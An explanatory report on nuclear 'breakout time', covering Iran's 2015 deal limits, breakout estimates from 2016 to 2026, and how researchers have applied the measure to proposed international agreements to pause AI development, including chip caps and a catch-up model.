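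Other reasonable inputs give a shorter time. The Wisconsin Project also calculated 12 months for 5,060 machines, but it assumed a smaller bomb and less productive centrifuges, and it left out the permitted stock. Including the stock while keeping the project's other inputs would give about nine months. Heinonen's inputs give nearly ten months. He wrote before the final terms were known, and said it was important to know what parameters Washington had used.

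*Uranium*, a chapter of a guide to the deal from Harvard's Belfer Center, estimates the breakout time under the deal at roughly a year. This assumes that the IR-1 centrifuges keep performing as inspectors had observed, several times below their theoretical capacity. It also assumes that Iran uses its existing cascades, which are not arranged to make highly enriched uranium efficiently. A cautious estimate could reasonably be nine to twelve months. Even nine months would leave governments about six months to respond to a concealed violation, compared with none before the deal.

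### The machines in storage

The deal let Iran store its surplus centrifuges instead of destroying them. Iran had about 18,500 IR-1s and 1,000 of the newer IR-2ms, and it moved roughly 12,400 IR-1s and all the IR-2ms into storage in a hall at the Natanz enrichment plant.

Heinonen rates an IR-2m at 5 SWU a year, so a thousand of them could do more work than all the IR-1s Iran was allowed to run. If Iran could reconnect a thousand IR-2ms on the first day of a breakout, its capacity would rise to about 9,550 SWU a year and its breakout time would fall to between five and six months. If it could also reconnect every stored IR-1, breakout time would be about two and a half months, no longer than before the deal.

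Reinstalling thousands of centrifuges would take time, because Iran had to remove the machines, the pipes that carried the gas and the electronics that controlled the motors. If the IR-2ms took three months to reinstall, breakout would take about seven months in all, which is at the lower end of the Institute for Science and International Security's estimate. The one-year figure therefore depends on Iran leaving its best machines in storage, or taking most of the year to get them running.

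Taking the machines out of storage would at least have been hard to hide, because they were under continuous monitoring. Iran could use the stored IR-1s only to replace broken ones. If it had begun to reinstall the IR-2ms, inspectors would probably have known within days, leaving most of the seven months for a response. Destroying the machines would have been safer for other countries, but Iran could not then have used them to return to a larger programme if the deal failed.

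### Was a year enough?

Before there was a deal, Robert Menendez, the Democratic chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, complained that giving up all the sanctions for a lead time of six to twelve months "is not far from where we are today", according to the Jerusalem Post's *Kerry*. John Kerry replied that Iran then needed only two months. Menendez was weighing a few extra months against sanctions that had taken years to build up and would be slower to rebuild than centrifuges would be to restart. His objection is weaker if Iran would otherwise have kept expanding its program. *Uranium* estimates that without an agreement Iran's breakout time might have shrunk to weeks or days.

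Heinonen worried about a slower kind of cheating, which he called "creep-out". Under the interim agreement of November 2013, Iran should have kept its stock of uranium gas enriched to 3.5% below about 7.5 tonnes, but he noted that no IAEA report since then had shown it below that level. Under the 2015 limits, each additional 100 kg of gas enriched to 3.67% would shorten breakout time by about 25 days. One such increase would probably not provoke a crisis, but a series of them could remove much of the one-year breakout time.

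The expiry of the limits caused a louder argument. In the April interview with NPR, Obama said that in years 13 to 15 Iran might have advanced centrifuges, and that breakout times "would have shrunk almost down to zero". KCUR (2015) reported that John Boehner, the Republican Speaker of the House, was among those who cited the remark as a sign that the plan was weak.

A State Department spokeswoman replied that Obama had been describing a world without a deal. The Times of Israel's *Washington walks back 'near-zero' Iran breakout time comment* (2015) found that explanation hard to follow, and the transcript does not support it. Obama went on to say that by years 13 and 14 the United States would have "much more insight" into Iran's capabilities, which would be true only if inspectors had been there under a deal. NPR's *Obama* (2015) reported that in August he gave a different answer, saying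 that after 15 years breakout time would return to roughly its 2015 level, "a matter of months".

The August answer fits the arithmetic better, at least while the cap on the stock lasted. According to *Uranium*, Iran's unpublished enrichment plan reportedly called for replacing the IR-1s with a few thousand IR-2ms or similar machines by the end of year 13. Three thousand IR-2ms would need about three and a half months to make one bomb's worth under the 300 kg cap, and about seven weeks once the cap ended in year 15 and Iran had built up a large stock. Contributors to the guide disagreed about the breakout time in year 15. Some expected two to three months, and others expected a few weeks if Iran perfected its most advanced machines. A breakout time close to zero would have required both those machines and a large stock.

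Not all defenders of the deal accepted that the decline would start in year 11. The Arms Control Association's *Understanding Breakout Calculations* says that agreed limits on advanced centrifuges would keep Iran's overall enrichment capacity steady in years 11 to 13. Outsiders could not check this against the guide's account because the enrichment plan was confidential.

Some critics overstated the problem. The Bipartisan Policy Center warned that Iran could start stockpiling advanced centrifuges in year eight, which would give it a "surge capacity" as soon as the first limits ended. But the deal's annex allowed Iran to make only 200 a year of each of two types until the end of year ten, and without rotors, the parts that spin. In year ten, Iran would have had several hundred machines that still needed rotors.

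Supporters and opponents compared the deal with different alternatives. Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, argued that the deal only delayed the threat, and he considered it a failure if Iran had a short breakout time in 2030. Obama compared the deal with having the same short breakout time immediately. He argued that 15 years of better warning was worth having even if Iran didn't change, and that a future president would still have the same options for stopping Iran. The strength of Netanyahu's objection depends largely on whether more pressure could have won permanent limits, which neither man could show.

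A one-year breakout time also could not do much about a secret plant, which Heinonen called the hardest violation to detect. Defenders of the deal argued that Iran would need secret sources of uranium ore and centrifuge rotors, because inspectors monitored both. But the rotor inventory began with what Iran declared, so it would miss any machines Iran had already hidden.

The deal also set deadlines for visits to suspicious sites. If Iran and the IAEA could not agree within 14 days of a request for access, a commission of the eight parties had seven days to decide what Iran must do, and Iran had three days to comply. Five votes were enough, so the United States, the three European countries and the EU could outvote Iran, Russia and China. Those 24 days are short compared with the four months that 3,000 IR-2ms in a hidden plant would take to enrich enough uranium for a bomb, but they would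 begin only after inspectors knew which site to ask to visit.

### How one number came to stand for the deal

Congress had until September 2015 to vote on rejecting the deal. Annex I alone has 82 numbered paragraphs, and its limits, which expire at different times, are stated in machines, kilograms and percentages. Breakout time converted the most important limits into months, so a lawmaker who knew nothing about centrifuges could compare Iran before and after the deal. Months were also a natural unit for deciding how soon the United States might have to act.

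The Senate had been using the number since at least April 2014, when Menendez and Kerry argued over whether a breakout time of six to twelve months was worth giving up the sanctions. Obama later said of the deal that "we're purchasing for 13, 14, 15 years assurances" that breakout would take at least a year. His opponents could accept that description and still dispute what the United States would have when those assurances expired, which is why his remark that breakout time could by then fall almost to zero did so much damage.

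The simplicity of breakout time as a measure had drawbacks for both sides. It didn't account for inspections, so a deal with the same caps on centrifuges and uranium but no inspectors would have had the same breakout time, despite being far worse. The number was also easy to misunderstand, and Kerry had to explain to senators that it meant the time needed to produce enough material for a single weapon.

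Obama could veto a congressional resolution rejecting the deal, so opponents needed two-thirds of both houses to stop it. They did not get enough votes, and the limits took effect in January 2016.

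## What has happened to Iran's breakout time since 2018?

Iran's breakout time fell from about a year to about a week between 2019 and 2022. It stayed at two weeks or less until Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants in June 2025, and since then nobody outside Iran has known enough to calculate it. No government or inspector has publicly shown that Iran built a bomb in those years, so people who accept the same estimates still disagree about whether the estimates were a useful warning.

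### From a year to a week

Donald Trump announced in May 2018 that the United States was leaving the nuclear deal. The deal allowed Iran 202.8 kg of enriched uranium (300 kg when weighed as gas), and Iran stayed within that limit until July 2019, when it had 205.0 kg. By February 2020 it had 1,020.9 kg, five times the limit.

The estimates below come from Albright and Burkhard and their later *Iranian Breakout Timeline Now at Zero* (2022); the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress; Bernard; Good Morning America; and PolitiFact. "The Institute" refers to the Institute for Science and International Security.

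| Date | Time for one bomb's worth | Who estimated it | What the estimate counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2016 | About 12 months | US government | 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges and 300 kg of gas at 3.67% |
| February 2020 | 3.8 months | The Institute | Stock enriched to between 2% and 4.5%; Iran reinstalls its stored IR-2m centrifuges |
| March 2022 | As little as one week | State Department official | Weapons-grade uranium for one weapon |
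| June 2022 | Zero | The Institute | 43.1 kg at 60%, treated as usable without more enrichment |
| September 2023 | 12 days | The Institute | 60% stock raised to weapons grade |
| July 2024 | One to two weeks | Antony Blinken, US secretary of state | Existing stock raised to about 90% |
| May 2025 | "Probably less than one week" | US Defense Intelligence Agency | Weapons-grade uranium for one weapon |
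| 10 June 2025 | About one week | General Michael Kurilla, US Central Command | Weapons-grade material from existing stocks and centrifuges |

The fall to 3.8 months came mainly from the larger stock. Albright and Burkhard calculated that 25 kg of weapons-grade uranium takes about 1,250 kg of uranium gas at 3.5%, or 900 kg at 4.5%. A state with that much can skip the longest stage, enriching natural uranium. Their estimate was still longer than the 2.2 months their calculator gives for the period just before the deal took effect.

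Iran cut its breakout time from months to a week by enriching uranium to 60%. No other country has enriched uranium that far without building nuclear weapons, according to The Korea Times' *The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme*, and the United States and its European allies see no civil justification for it. In January 2023, Iran produced very small amounts of uranium enriched to 84%, according to *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?*.

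The Institute's estimate rose from zero in 2022 to 12 days in 2023, but the two figures use different definitions. The first assumes that Iran could use 60% uranium directly in a crude explosive, while the second includes the time to enrich that uranium to weapons grade. In 2022 Albright and Burkhard put this last step at a few weeks, so on a consistent definition the breakout time was probably still falling.

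According to Army Recognition, US Strategic Command also said in 2025 that Iran's breakout time had dropped from 10–15 days to under a week, because Iran had more highly enriched uranium and more advanced centrifuges.

### What the estimates stopped showing

After 2022 the one-bomb estimate could hardly fall further, but Iran's programme kept growing. Its stock of uranium enriched to 60% rose tenfold, from 43.1 kg to 440.9 kg by June 2025, with little effect on the estimates in the table.

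The estimated time to make enough material for several bombs fell much more. In June 2022 Albright and Burkhard estimated that Iran would need six months to make enough for five bombs. In September 2023 the Institute estimated that it could make enough for six in a month. Kurilla said in June 2025 that Iran could have enough for up to ten in three weeks. Governments tracking only the time to a first bomb would have missed most of this change.

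American estimates of the time Iran would need to finish a weapon did not track its breakout time. When negotiators concluded the deal in 2015, US intelligence agencies thought Iran would need a year for the steps other than making the fissile material, according to the Congressional Research Service. They assumed that Iran could do those steps while it made the material, so under the deal it was about a year from a weapon. In April 2022, when breakout time was about a week, a State Department official still put the other steps at about a year.

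On these figures, the collapse of the deal had not yet shortened the time Iran needed to finish a weapon, but it had greatly reduced the warning others would get. Under the deal, Iran could finish in a year only by spending nearly all of that year enriching uranium at plants that inspectors visited. By 2022 it could do the hidden work first and leave the enrichment for the last week.

The time needed for the hidden work then seems to have shortened too. In March 2023 testimony cited by the Congressional Research Service, General Mark Milley, then the top US military officer, said Iran would need several months to make a bomb, but he did not explain his assumptions. By 2025 US agencies estimated that producing the material and building the bomb would take three to six months in total. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* reports that American and Israeli intelligence had detected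 Iranian computer modelling, explosives work and metallurgical research from about March 2024. None of this could affect breakout time, which was already a week or two.

Small concessions did not change the estimate either. Under an informal understanding with Washington in mid-2023, Iran slowed its production of 60% uranium. It sped up again that November, after the IAEA's board had met without censuring it. In early 2024 Iran diluted a little of its 60% stock, reducing it for the first time, but not by enough to change breakout time. Both sides treated the size of the stock as politically important even when changes in it did not affect breakout time, the measure they usually quoted.

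### The strikes and the war

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its inspection agreement, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program*. On the same day Iran told the agency about its new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors were due there on 13 June but had to cancel because Israel began bombing that day, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran tells U.N. nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*. The United States soon joined the attacks, which lasted until 24 June. The IAEA (2025) reported that it had stopped all field verification for safety reasons, with Iran's agreement.

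Israel and the United States argued that Iran was getting too close to being able to make a weapon. The IAEA said it had no credible indication of a coordinated weapons programme, and US intelligence agencies publicly assessed in 2025 that Iran was not building a weapon. These positions are compatible because the attackers were describing what Iran could do, while the agencies were describing what they had seen it doing.

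The Institute concluded that the bombing knocked out nearly 22,000 centrifuges at Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan and left "no identifiable route" to weapons-grade uranium at those plants, according to Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025). That conclusion covers only the plants inspectors knew about.

Officials disagreed widely about how far the strikes had set Iran back. A leaked, low-confidence Defense Intelligence Agency assessment estimated a delay of only months, according to CSIS. The Pentagon said one to two years, and Israel's atomic energy commission said "many years", according to the Arms Control Association's *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program*. The estimates may differ partly because rebuilding three large plants would take far longer than enriching the existing 60% uranium in a small one.

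The fate of that uranium remained uncertain after the strikes. Satellite images taken days before the American attack showed bulldozers and trucks, which led some experts to suspect that Iran had moved it, according to Fortune (2025). Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said in March 2026 that the uranium was "under the rubble" and that Iran had no plan to recover it. The IAEA believes it is still in Iran.

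On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked again and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Trump listed preventing an Iranian nuclear weapon among his aims, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Military Operations Against Iran's Missile and Nuclear Programs* (2026). Some members of Congress questioned the operation because Trump had said that the June 2025 strikes "completely and totally obliterated" Iran's main enrichment plants.

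Reports differ on whether the new war's attacks hit Iran's nuclear sites. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026) reports that the attackers hit Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan again. The Times of Israel's *US, European powers press Iran to end 'stonewalling' on nuclear site inspections* reports that there have been no major strikes on nuclear sites since June 2025. Both could be right if the later attacks were small. Either way, US intelligence agencies did not change their estimate that Iran would need nine months to a year to produce the nuclear material and build a bomb. Reuters, in a story carried by Arab News, inferred that slowing Iran much further might require removing or destroying its highly enriched uranium.

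The two sides agreed a truce on 7 April, and in June they signed a 14-point memorandum in which Iran reaffirmed that it would not develop nuclear weapons. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, then expected inspections to resume, according to Deccan Chronicle's *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026). Inspections did not resume at the bombed sites. In September the IAEA's board reported Iran's non-compliance to the UN Security Council, according to Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections*.

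### Why nobody can calculate the figure now

By November 2026, inspectors had not visited any of the bombed sites for 17 months. The only Iranian facility they had visited since the 2026 war began was the power station at Bushehr, which runs on Russian fuel. IAEA guidelines call for monthly checks on highly enriched uranium. In its November report, the agency could not account for the 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, or for another 8,599.6 kg enriched to lower levels, according to The Business Times. Grossi therefore could not rule out that Iran had diverted some of it.

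Iran has given several reasons for refusing access. It told the IAEA that talks could not proceed while Trump was threatening new attacks. A deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, said the sites would stay closed until the war ended for good, and suggested that the inspections were probably meant to assess how well American weapons had worked. On 29 November Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said the IAEA must first condemn the strikes, according to JNS. The United States, Britain, France and Germany reply that there is no technical obstacle to a visit and that a state cannot suspend its inspection agreement on its own.

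By 2021 the IAEA had lost track of how many centrifuges Iran was making. Analysts could still calculate breakout time at the declared plants, because inspectors kept counting the centrifuges and measuring the uranium there. In June 2025 analysts lost both the counts and the measurements.

The same formula shows how much depends on the missing information. Suppose Iran has one hidden cascade of 175 IR-6 centrifuges, each producing 5.2 SWU a year, or ten such cascades. Before any time for setting up, and with 0.3% uranium-235 left in the waste, one bomb's worth would take:

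| Richest material Iran can still use | One cascade | Ten cascades |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 7 weeks | 5 days |
| 20% | 7 months | 3 weeks |
| 3.5% | 2.2 years | 11 weeks |
| Natural uranium | 5.9 years | 7 months |

These times run from five days to almost six years, and Iran might also have no working cascade at all. The IAEA believes that slightly more than 200 kg of 60% enriched uranium is in the Isfahan tunnels. That would be enough for about four bombs if Iran could reach it and enrich it further, so the first row may well apply. But nobody outside Iran knows which column does.

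Outsiders still have some evidence of what Iran is doing. Grossi told the Security Council on 28 October that the IAEA had seen no attempt to repair or rebuild the damaged plants, and even Israel does not allege that Iran is enriching. Stephen N R's *Has Iran moved closer to a nuclear bomb* reports no verified evidence of a move towards a bomb. But Iran might also be able to enrich at the new plant at Isfahan. Diplomats say it is in tunnels that American bombs left largely intact, and the IAEA does not know its condition.

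The American estimate of nine months to a year therefore depends on intelligence about sites and stocks that no inspector can examine, so outside analysts cannot check it against inspectors' data as they could with breakout estimates made before June 2025.

### A "meaningful" cut

In October 2026 JD Vance, the US vice president, told Reuters that Iran must make a "meaningful" reduction in its enrichment capacity to satisfy American demands and end the war. He did not make clear what that meant, and The Korea Times notes that the demand could refer to purity, output or the number of sites. Iran was not known to be enriching, so any reduction would probably be measured against its capacity before the strikes.

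Cutting Iran's enrichment capacity would do little to lengthen its breakout time if it kept its 60% uranium. In February 2025 its operating centrifuges had a capacity of about 43,800 separative work units (SWU) a year. A 90% cut would leave about 4,400, close to what the 2015 deal allowed. At that capacity, Iran would need about 15 months to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb from natural uranium, but only about ten days if it started with its 60% uranium.

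Iran is resisting the other half of such a bargain. In mid-November Mohammad Javad Larijani, a former adviser to the supreme leader, rejected demands that Iran give up its 60% stock. He said Iran might enrich uranium to 90% for nuclear propulsion, though this was not an official decision. Inspectors would also have to count Iran's centrifuges before anyone could say how much capacity it had given up.

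### What the record says about the measure

Breakout time failed as a forecast of whether Iran would build a bomb. For more than three years, Iran could have made a bomb's worth of weapons-grade uranium in two weeks or less, but it stopped at 60% enrichment. Governments could not tell from the estimate whether a state was about to build a bomb or preferred to stay close to building one.

But the Institute had always presented its estimate as a credible worst case. Its *The Iran Threat Geiger Counter*, which scores the danger from Iran, includes a short breakout time as only one of six components. The others include hostile actions, lack of transparency and work on weapons. Iran's restraint is also weak evidence that a short breakout time is harmless, since a state that nobody was watching might have behaved differently. Inspectors were visiting Iran almost every day, so its leaders had reason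 to expect that others would notice a dash for a bomb and attack.

Some critics argue that the short breakout time helped bring on the attack. Kurilla gave his estimate three days before Israel struck, and the Trump administration repeatedly said that Iran was "weeks away" from a weapon. Just Security describes a consensus about Iran's enrichment capability but debate over whether Iran could or would build the weapon itself, which makes the breakout estimate the least disputed part of the case for war.

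Short breakout time doesn't explain when Israel attacked the enrichment plants, however. Breakout time had been one to two weeks since 2022, yet Israel left the plants alone when it struck Iran in October 2024. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* identifies Iran's expanded weapons research as a key factor in Israel's decision to attack in June 2025. By then Israel had also destroyed Iran's best air defences and crippled Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia that Iran relied on to retaliate. The United States and Israel attacked again in February 2026, when Iran was not enriching uranium and its three main plants were out of action, so a short calculated breakout time can't have been necessary for an attack.

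Being close to a bomb gave Iran some leverage at first. The United States twice held back from censuring it at the IAEA, in November 2023 and March 2024, partly for fear that it would expand its programme. In April 2024 the general guarding Iran's nuclear sites warned that the country would rethink its nuclear doctrine if Israel attacked them. Israel did so 14 months later, and there is no public evidence that Iran then carried out the threat. According to *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?*, Iran arguably met all of Fuhrmann's conditions for deterring attack without a bomb, which makes the attack hard to explain with his theory. Fuhrmann could reply that by 2025 the programme no longer looked restrained.

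Supporters of the 2015 deal can point out that its limits would still have applied in June 2025, since the centrifuge limits would have lasted until January 2026 and the stock limit until January 2031. A compliant Iran would have had enough enriched uranium for about a quarter of a bomb, with none at 60%. If inspectors had lost track of that stock, it would have mattered far less than losing track of the 440.9 kg at 60% that Iran actually had. Other governments would still have had most of a year to respond if Iran had shut the inspectors out.

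This comparison assumes that the United States had stayed in the deal and Iran had kept complying. Albright and Burkhard argued in 2022 that any new deal would be a short-term fix, because Iran had shown that it could quickly rebuild what it took apart. State Department officials partly agreed. They estimated that even a full return to the limits would give a breakout time of less than a year, because Iran had learned to run better centrifuges and could use them in a breakout. Some of the lost time therefore could not be recovered, but a breakout time of several months would still have been much longer than a week.

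The record is less encouraging about whether governments use the warning they get. Iran's breakout time fell to one week 32 months after it first breached the stock limit, and the IAEA reported along the way that Iran's stock was growing. Other governments had far longer than the year American negotiators had wanted, but each step was too small to force a decision. When Israel and the United States used force, breakout time had been about a week for more than three years.

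## How has breakout time been applied to agreements on AI between states?

If two governments agreed to stop building more powerful AI, each would want to know how long the other would need to gain a dangerous capability if it cheated. Since 2025 a few researchers have called this period breakout time and used it to design or test possible agreements, though no government has signed one. Their estimates are much rougher than those for Iran, because no inspectors count AI chips and nobody knows what the AI equivalent of 25 kg of uranium-235 would be.

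### What a state would be breaking out to

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) defines breakout time as the time a country would take to "develop dangerous AI capabilities or do certain AI activities", probably in breach of an agreement. Barnett and Scher work for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit which expects that AI far more capable than humans would probably cause human extinction if it were built soon. Barnett and Scher want governments to prepare the means to halt advanced AI development worldwide, and eventually to use them.

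Barnett and Scher's definition covers several lengths of time. A state without AI chips would have to make or obtain them, build a data centre and then train a model, while a state that already had the chips would only need to train the model. Barnett and Scher ask how long China or North Korea would need to secretly make a chip comparable to Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, and how long a state would need to build a hidden data centre. They list these as research questions and give no figures.

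They rely on the measure most heavily in Threat of Sabotage, a scenario without a treaty. In it, countries keep each other's AI weak by threatening to disrupt advanced projects, first with cyberattacks and in extreme cases by destroying data centres. This can be stable only if governments can detect and respond to a dangerous project faster than any country can break out. American officials applied the same reasoning to Iran when they sought a year's warning.

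Governments could make this easier by watching each other more closely, as they did under the Treaty on Open Skies, which allowed reconnaissance flights over members' territory. They could also lengthen breakout time by dismantling data centres and chip factories. Barnett and Scher compare this to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, under which naval powers destroyed some of their ships.

Dismantling hardware might not be enough, however. Barnett and Scher warn that once AI systems can automate AI research, breakout times may be very short even for a state with few chips. Governments might then have to delete those systems and go back to weaker ones. Deletion would be hard to verify, since a government could keep a hidden copy.

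### Capping chips and training runs

In November 2025 MIRI published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would limit the computation that developers may use to train a model, measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations on a chip). It would also forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

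The two limits work together, much as the limits on centrifuges and uranium did in the Iran deal. The training cap is the amount of work a cheat would have to do, and the chip limit is how fast it could do it in secret. An H100 performs up to 989 trillion operations a second, so 16 of them perform about 1.6 × 10^16. Dividing each training limit by that rate gives:

| Training limit | Rule | Time for 16 H100s at full speed |
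|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | Above this, American and Chinese inspectors must approve the run | 7 days |
| 10^23 FLOP | Ban on any further training of an existing model above this | 10 weeks |
| 10^24 FLOP | Ban on any training above this | 2 years |

Real training doesn't use chips at full speed. At half capacity, as Scher and colleagues assume when they estimate the cost of training runs, the last figure would be four years. This is why they expect the chip limit to make an illegally large run impractical.

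The estimate depends on the number of hidden chips, which outsiders would not know. On the same full-speed assumption, a state could reach the cap of 10^24 FLOP in:

| Hidden H100s | Time to reach the cap |
|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years |
| 32 | 1 year |
| 100 | 4 months |
| 1,000 | 12 days |
| 10,000 | 28 hours |

To guarantee a year's warning, inspectors would have to be sure that no state was hiding more than about 32 chips. Scher and colleagues accept that this means finding existing chips as well as tracking new ones. They would use sales records, power consumption, intelligence and inspections.

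These times measure how long it would take to exceed the cap on training computation, and a model over the cap would not necessarily be dangerous. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24, so both are over it. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much computation a dangerous model would take, and they think setting the cap too high would be far worse than setting it too low. If a dangerous model took a thousand times as much computation as the cap, 10,000 hidden chips would need more than three years to train it, rather than the 28 hours they would need to reach the cap. An estimate of the time needed to train a dangerous model is therefore only as reliable as the guess about how much computation it would take.

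With uranium, the work needed for a bomb stays the same from year to year. With AI, the computation needed to reach a given level of capability has been falling as researchers find more efficient ways to train models. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it falls to a third each year. If that continued, a capability that 16 chips need two years to reach today could take them eight months after one year of progress, and under three months after two. A single breakthrough could have nearly the same effect as those two years of progress. Scher and colleagues also cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind current language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2.

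The proposed treaty would therefore restrict research as well as training. Developers could use only approved techniques for the larger permitted runs, and governments would check on researchers through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. The head of the treaty's technical body could also lower the training caps immediately in an emergency. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both agreed to keep it.

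### The chips that inspectors can see

The 16-chip limit targets sneak-out and does little to prevent an open breakout at sites inspectors know about. The draft would let countries keep their data centres and continue running existing AI models in them. A government that took back 100,000 of its own monitored H100s could pass the cap in under three hours at full speed.

Scher and colleagues raise this objection themselves. They estimate that if governments scrapped existing chips and the industry that makes them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild, giving others plenty of time to intervene. They decided against this approach because they wanted to preserve the use of current AI. They think strong verification and a real willingness to enforce the agreement would be enough to stop a rogue state.

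That reply depends on governments deciding quickly, which they did not do as Iran's breakout time shrank over nearly three years. The reply is stronger if a dangerous model would take far more computation than the cap, because the state would then have to keep training for weeks or months at sites everyone could see. Still, these limits would not guarantee a period of warning.

Governments could instead choose a warning time first, as negotiators did with Iran, and then work out which limits would provide it. They could allow a stronger AI model with fewer chips, or a weaker one with more chips. To set these limits, they would need a way to estimate how long a rival would take to advance from the permitted level. They would also need a generous margin for error. If they wanted at least a year of warning and thought their estimate could be three times too long, they would have to aim for three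 years.

### How long a rival would take to catch up

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to estimate breakout time for an agreement on AI. The economist Li Gan models a pause between two countries, one of which is ahead in AI, and asks how long the follower would take to catch up if it secretly continued development while the leader kept its word. The danger in his model is being overtaken, so he doesn't need to specify how much computation a dangerous AI system would require.

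The follower makes progress in two ways. It does its own research, which in the simplest version adds a fixed amount a each month. It also borrows from the leader, for example by learning methods that the leader developed. Borrowing closes a fixed share d of the remaining gap G each month, so:

follower's monthly progress = a + d × G

Once the leader stops, the gap shrinks by this amount. Borrowing helps less and less as the gap narrows, because there is less left to copy, and by the end the follower is relying almost entirely on its own research. Solving the equation for the moment when the gap reaches zero gives the catch-up time:

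T = (1/d) × ln(1 + u)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and u is the ratio of borrowed progress to the follower's own progress when the leader stops. If borrowing closes about 13% of the gap each month and u is 3.9, then T is 1.59 divided by 0.13, or about 12 months.

In this example the follower starts six months behind. It would catch up in six months if all its progress came from its own research at a steady rate. It takes twice as long because most of its speed came from copying the leader, which has now stopped. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone might last around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. Gan's reasoning suggests the same lead could last longer.

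The formula assumes that the follower's research never speeds up. In Gan's full model it does, because the follower gains computing power and better AI helps with research. He also starts that model at 12 months, but with borrowing that closes 10.6% of the gap each month and provides 81% of the follower's initial progress. With those values, the simple formula would give about 16 months, and the acceleration accounts for the four-month difference.

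A mutual pause is safe for the leader only if detecting cheating and responding to it take less than T in total. In Gan's proposal, the leader responds by resuming its own development. It stays ahead if it resumes before the follower catches up and then progresses at least as fast as the follower does through its own research.

### Why a pause gets harder to police

Gan's main result is that catch-up time shrinks during a pause even if nobody cheats. Both countries stop improving their AI, so the gap between them stays the same. But he assumes that they keep adding chips, with total computing power doubling every six months. A follower that started cheating later would therefore do so with more chips:

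| Month of the pause when cheating starts | Time for the follower to catch up |
|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months |
| 6 | 10.3 months |
| 12 | 8.6 months |
| 18 | 7.1 months |
| 24 | 5.7 months |

Inspectors who could detect cheating within ten months would be fast enough at the start of the pause, but too slow a year later. They would have to detect cheating faster as the pause went on, or the pause would have to end sooner.

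Iran would have posed a similar problem if it had stayed under its uranium limit while installing more centrifuges every month. The 2015 deal prevented this by capping the centrifuges. In Gan's model, too, the catch-up time falls only because computing power grows, so an agreement that also froze the number of chips would keep the time from shrinking. Gan assumes this growth and doesn't examine a freeze. Scher and colleagues propose tracking new chips but not stopping countries from making them.

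Governments could also lengthen the catch-up time by slowing the follower. According to Gan, cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter, for example by restricting its access to chips, would raise the starting catch-up time from 12 months to 13.5. Halving the rate at which it borrows research would raise it to 14.9. On these figures, guarding research secrets could add more time than restricting hardware, although Gan doesn't estimate what either would cost.

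Secrecy has a drawback that his model leaves out. Barnett and Scher point out that countries can deter each other only if they can see each other's progress. A developer secure enough to keep its methods from a rival could also keep that rival from seeing whether the developer was cheating. Tighter security would therefore lengthen breakout time but might also make a breakout take longer to detect.

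### How much monitoring governments would pay for

Even if inspectors could detect cheating in time, governments might not want to pay for them. Gan represents this as a game in which each country decides whether to honour the pause or cheat. He assigns a value to each outcome, taking into account the risk of catastrophe, the value of controlling advanced AI and the cost of developing it:

| Outcome for a country | Value |
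|---|---|
| It cheats and the rival doesn't respond in time | 3.2 |
| Both countries honour the pause | 2.5 |
| Both countries race | 1.0 |
| It honours the pause while the rival cheats undetected | 0.6 |

A country that cheats gets 3.2 if it isn't caught in time and 1.0 if it is, because its rival then starts developing again and the race resumes. Honouring the pause gives a certain 2.5, so cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of being caught in time reaches 32%.

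That chance depends on how closely the countries monitor each other and on how long they have. If monitoring would produce an average of m discoveries a month, and the rival has w months to act, then:

chance of detection in time = 1 − e^(−m × w)

For the chance of detection to reach 32%, m × w must be at least 0.383, where m is the expected number of discoveries per month and w is the window in months. Each country gets 2.5 from a joint pause and 1.0 from a race, so it won't spend more than the difference, 1.5, on monitoring. Gan sets the cost of monitoring at 27 × m, so m can't exceed 0.056, or about one discovery every 18 months. The window must then be at least 6.9 months. The follower's catch-up time falls below this after 18.9 months of the pause, and from then on enough monitoring to deter cheating would cost more than the pause is worth.

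The result changes a good deal with the assumptions:

| Assumption changed | Last month in which the pause can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Cannot start |
| The leader needs two months to resume development | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The leader expects 55% of the control after a race, not 50% | 10.8 |
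| Both countries must do the same amount of safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Cannot start |

The figure of 31.8 months is a limit of the calculation because Gan's pause lasts 36 months, and by month 31.8 a cheat would no longer have time to catch up before the leader was due to resume.

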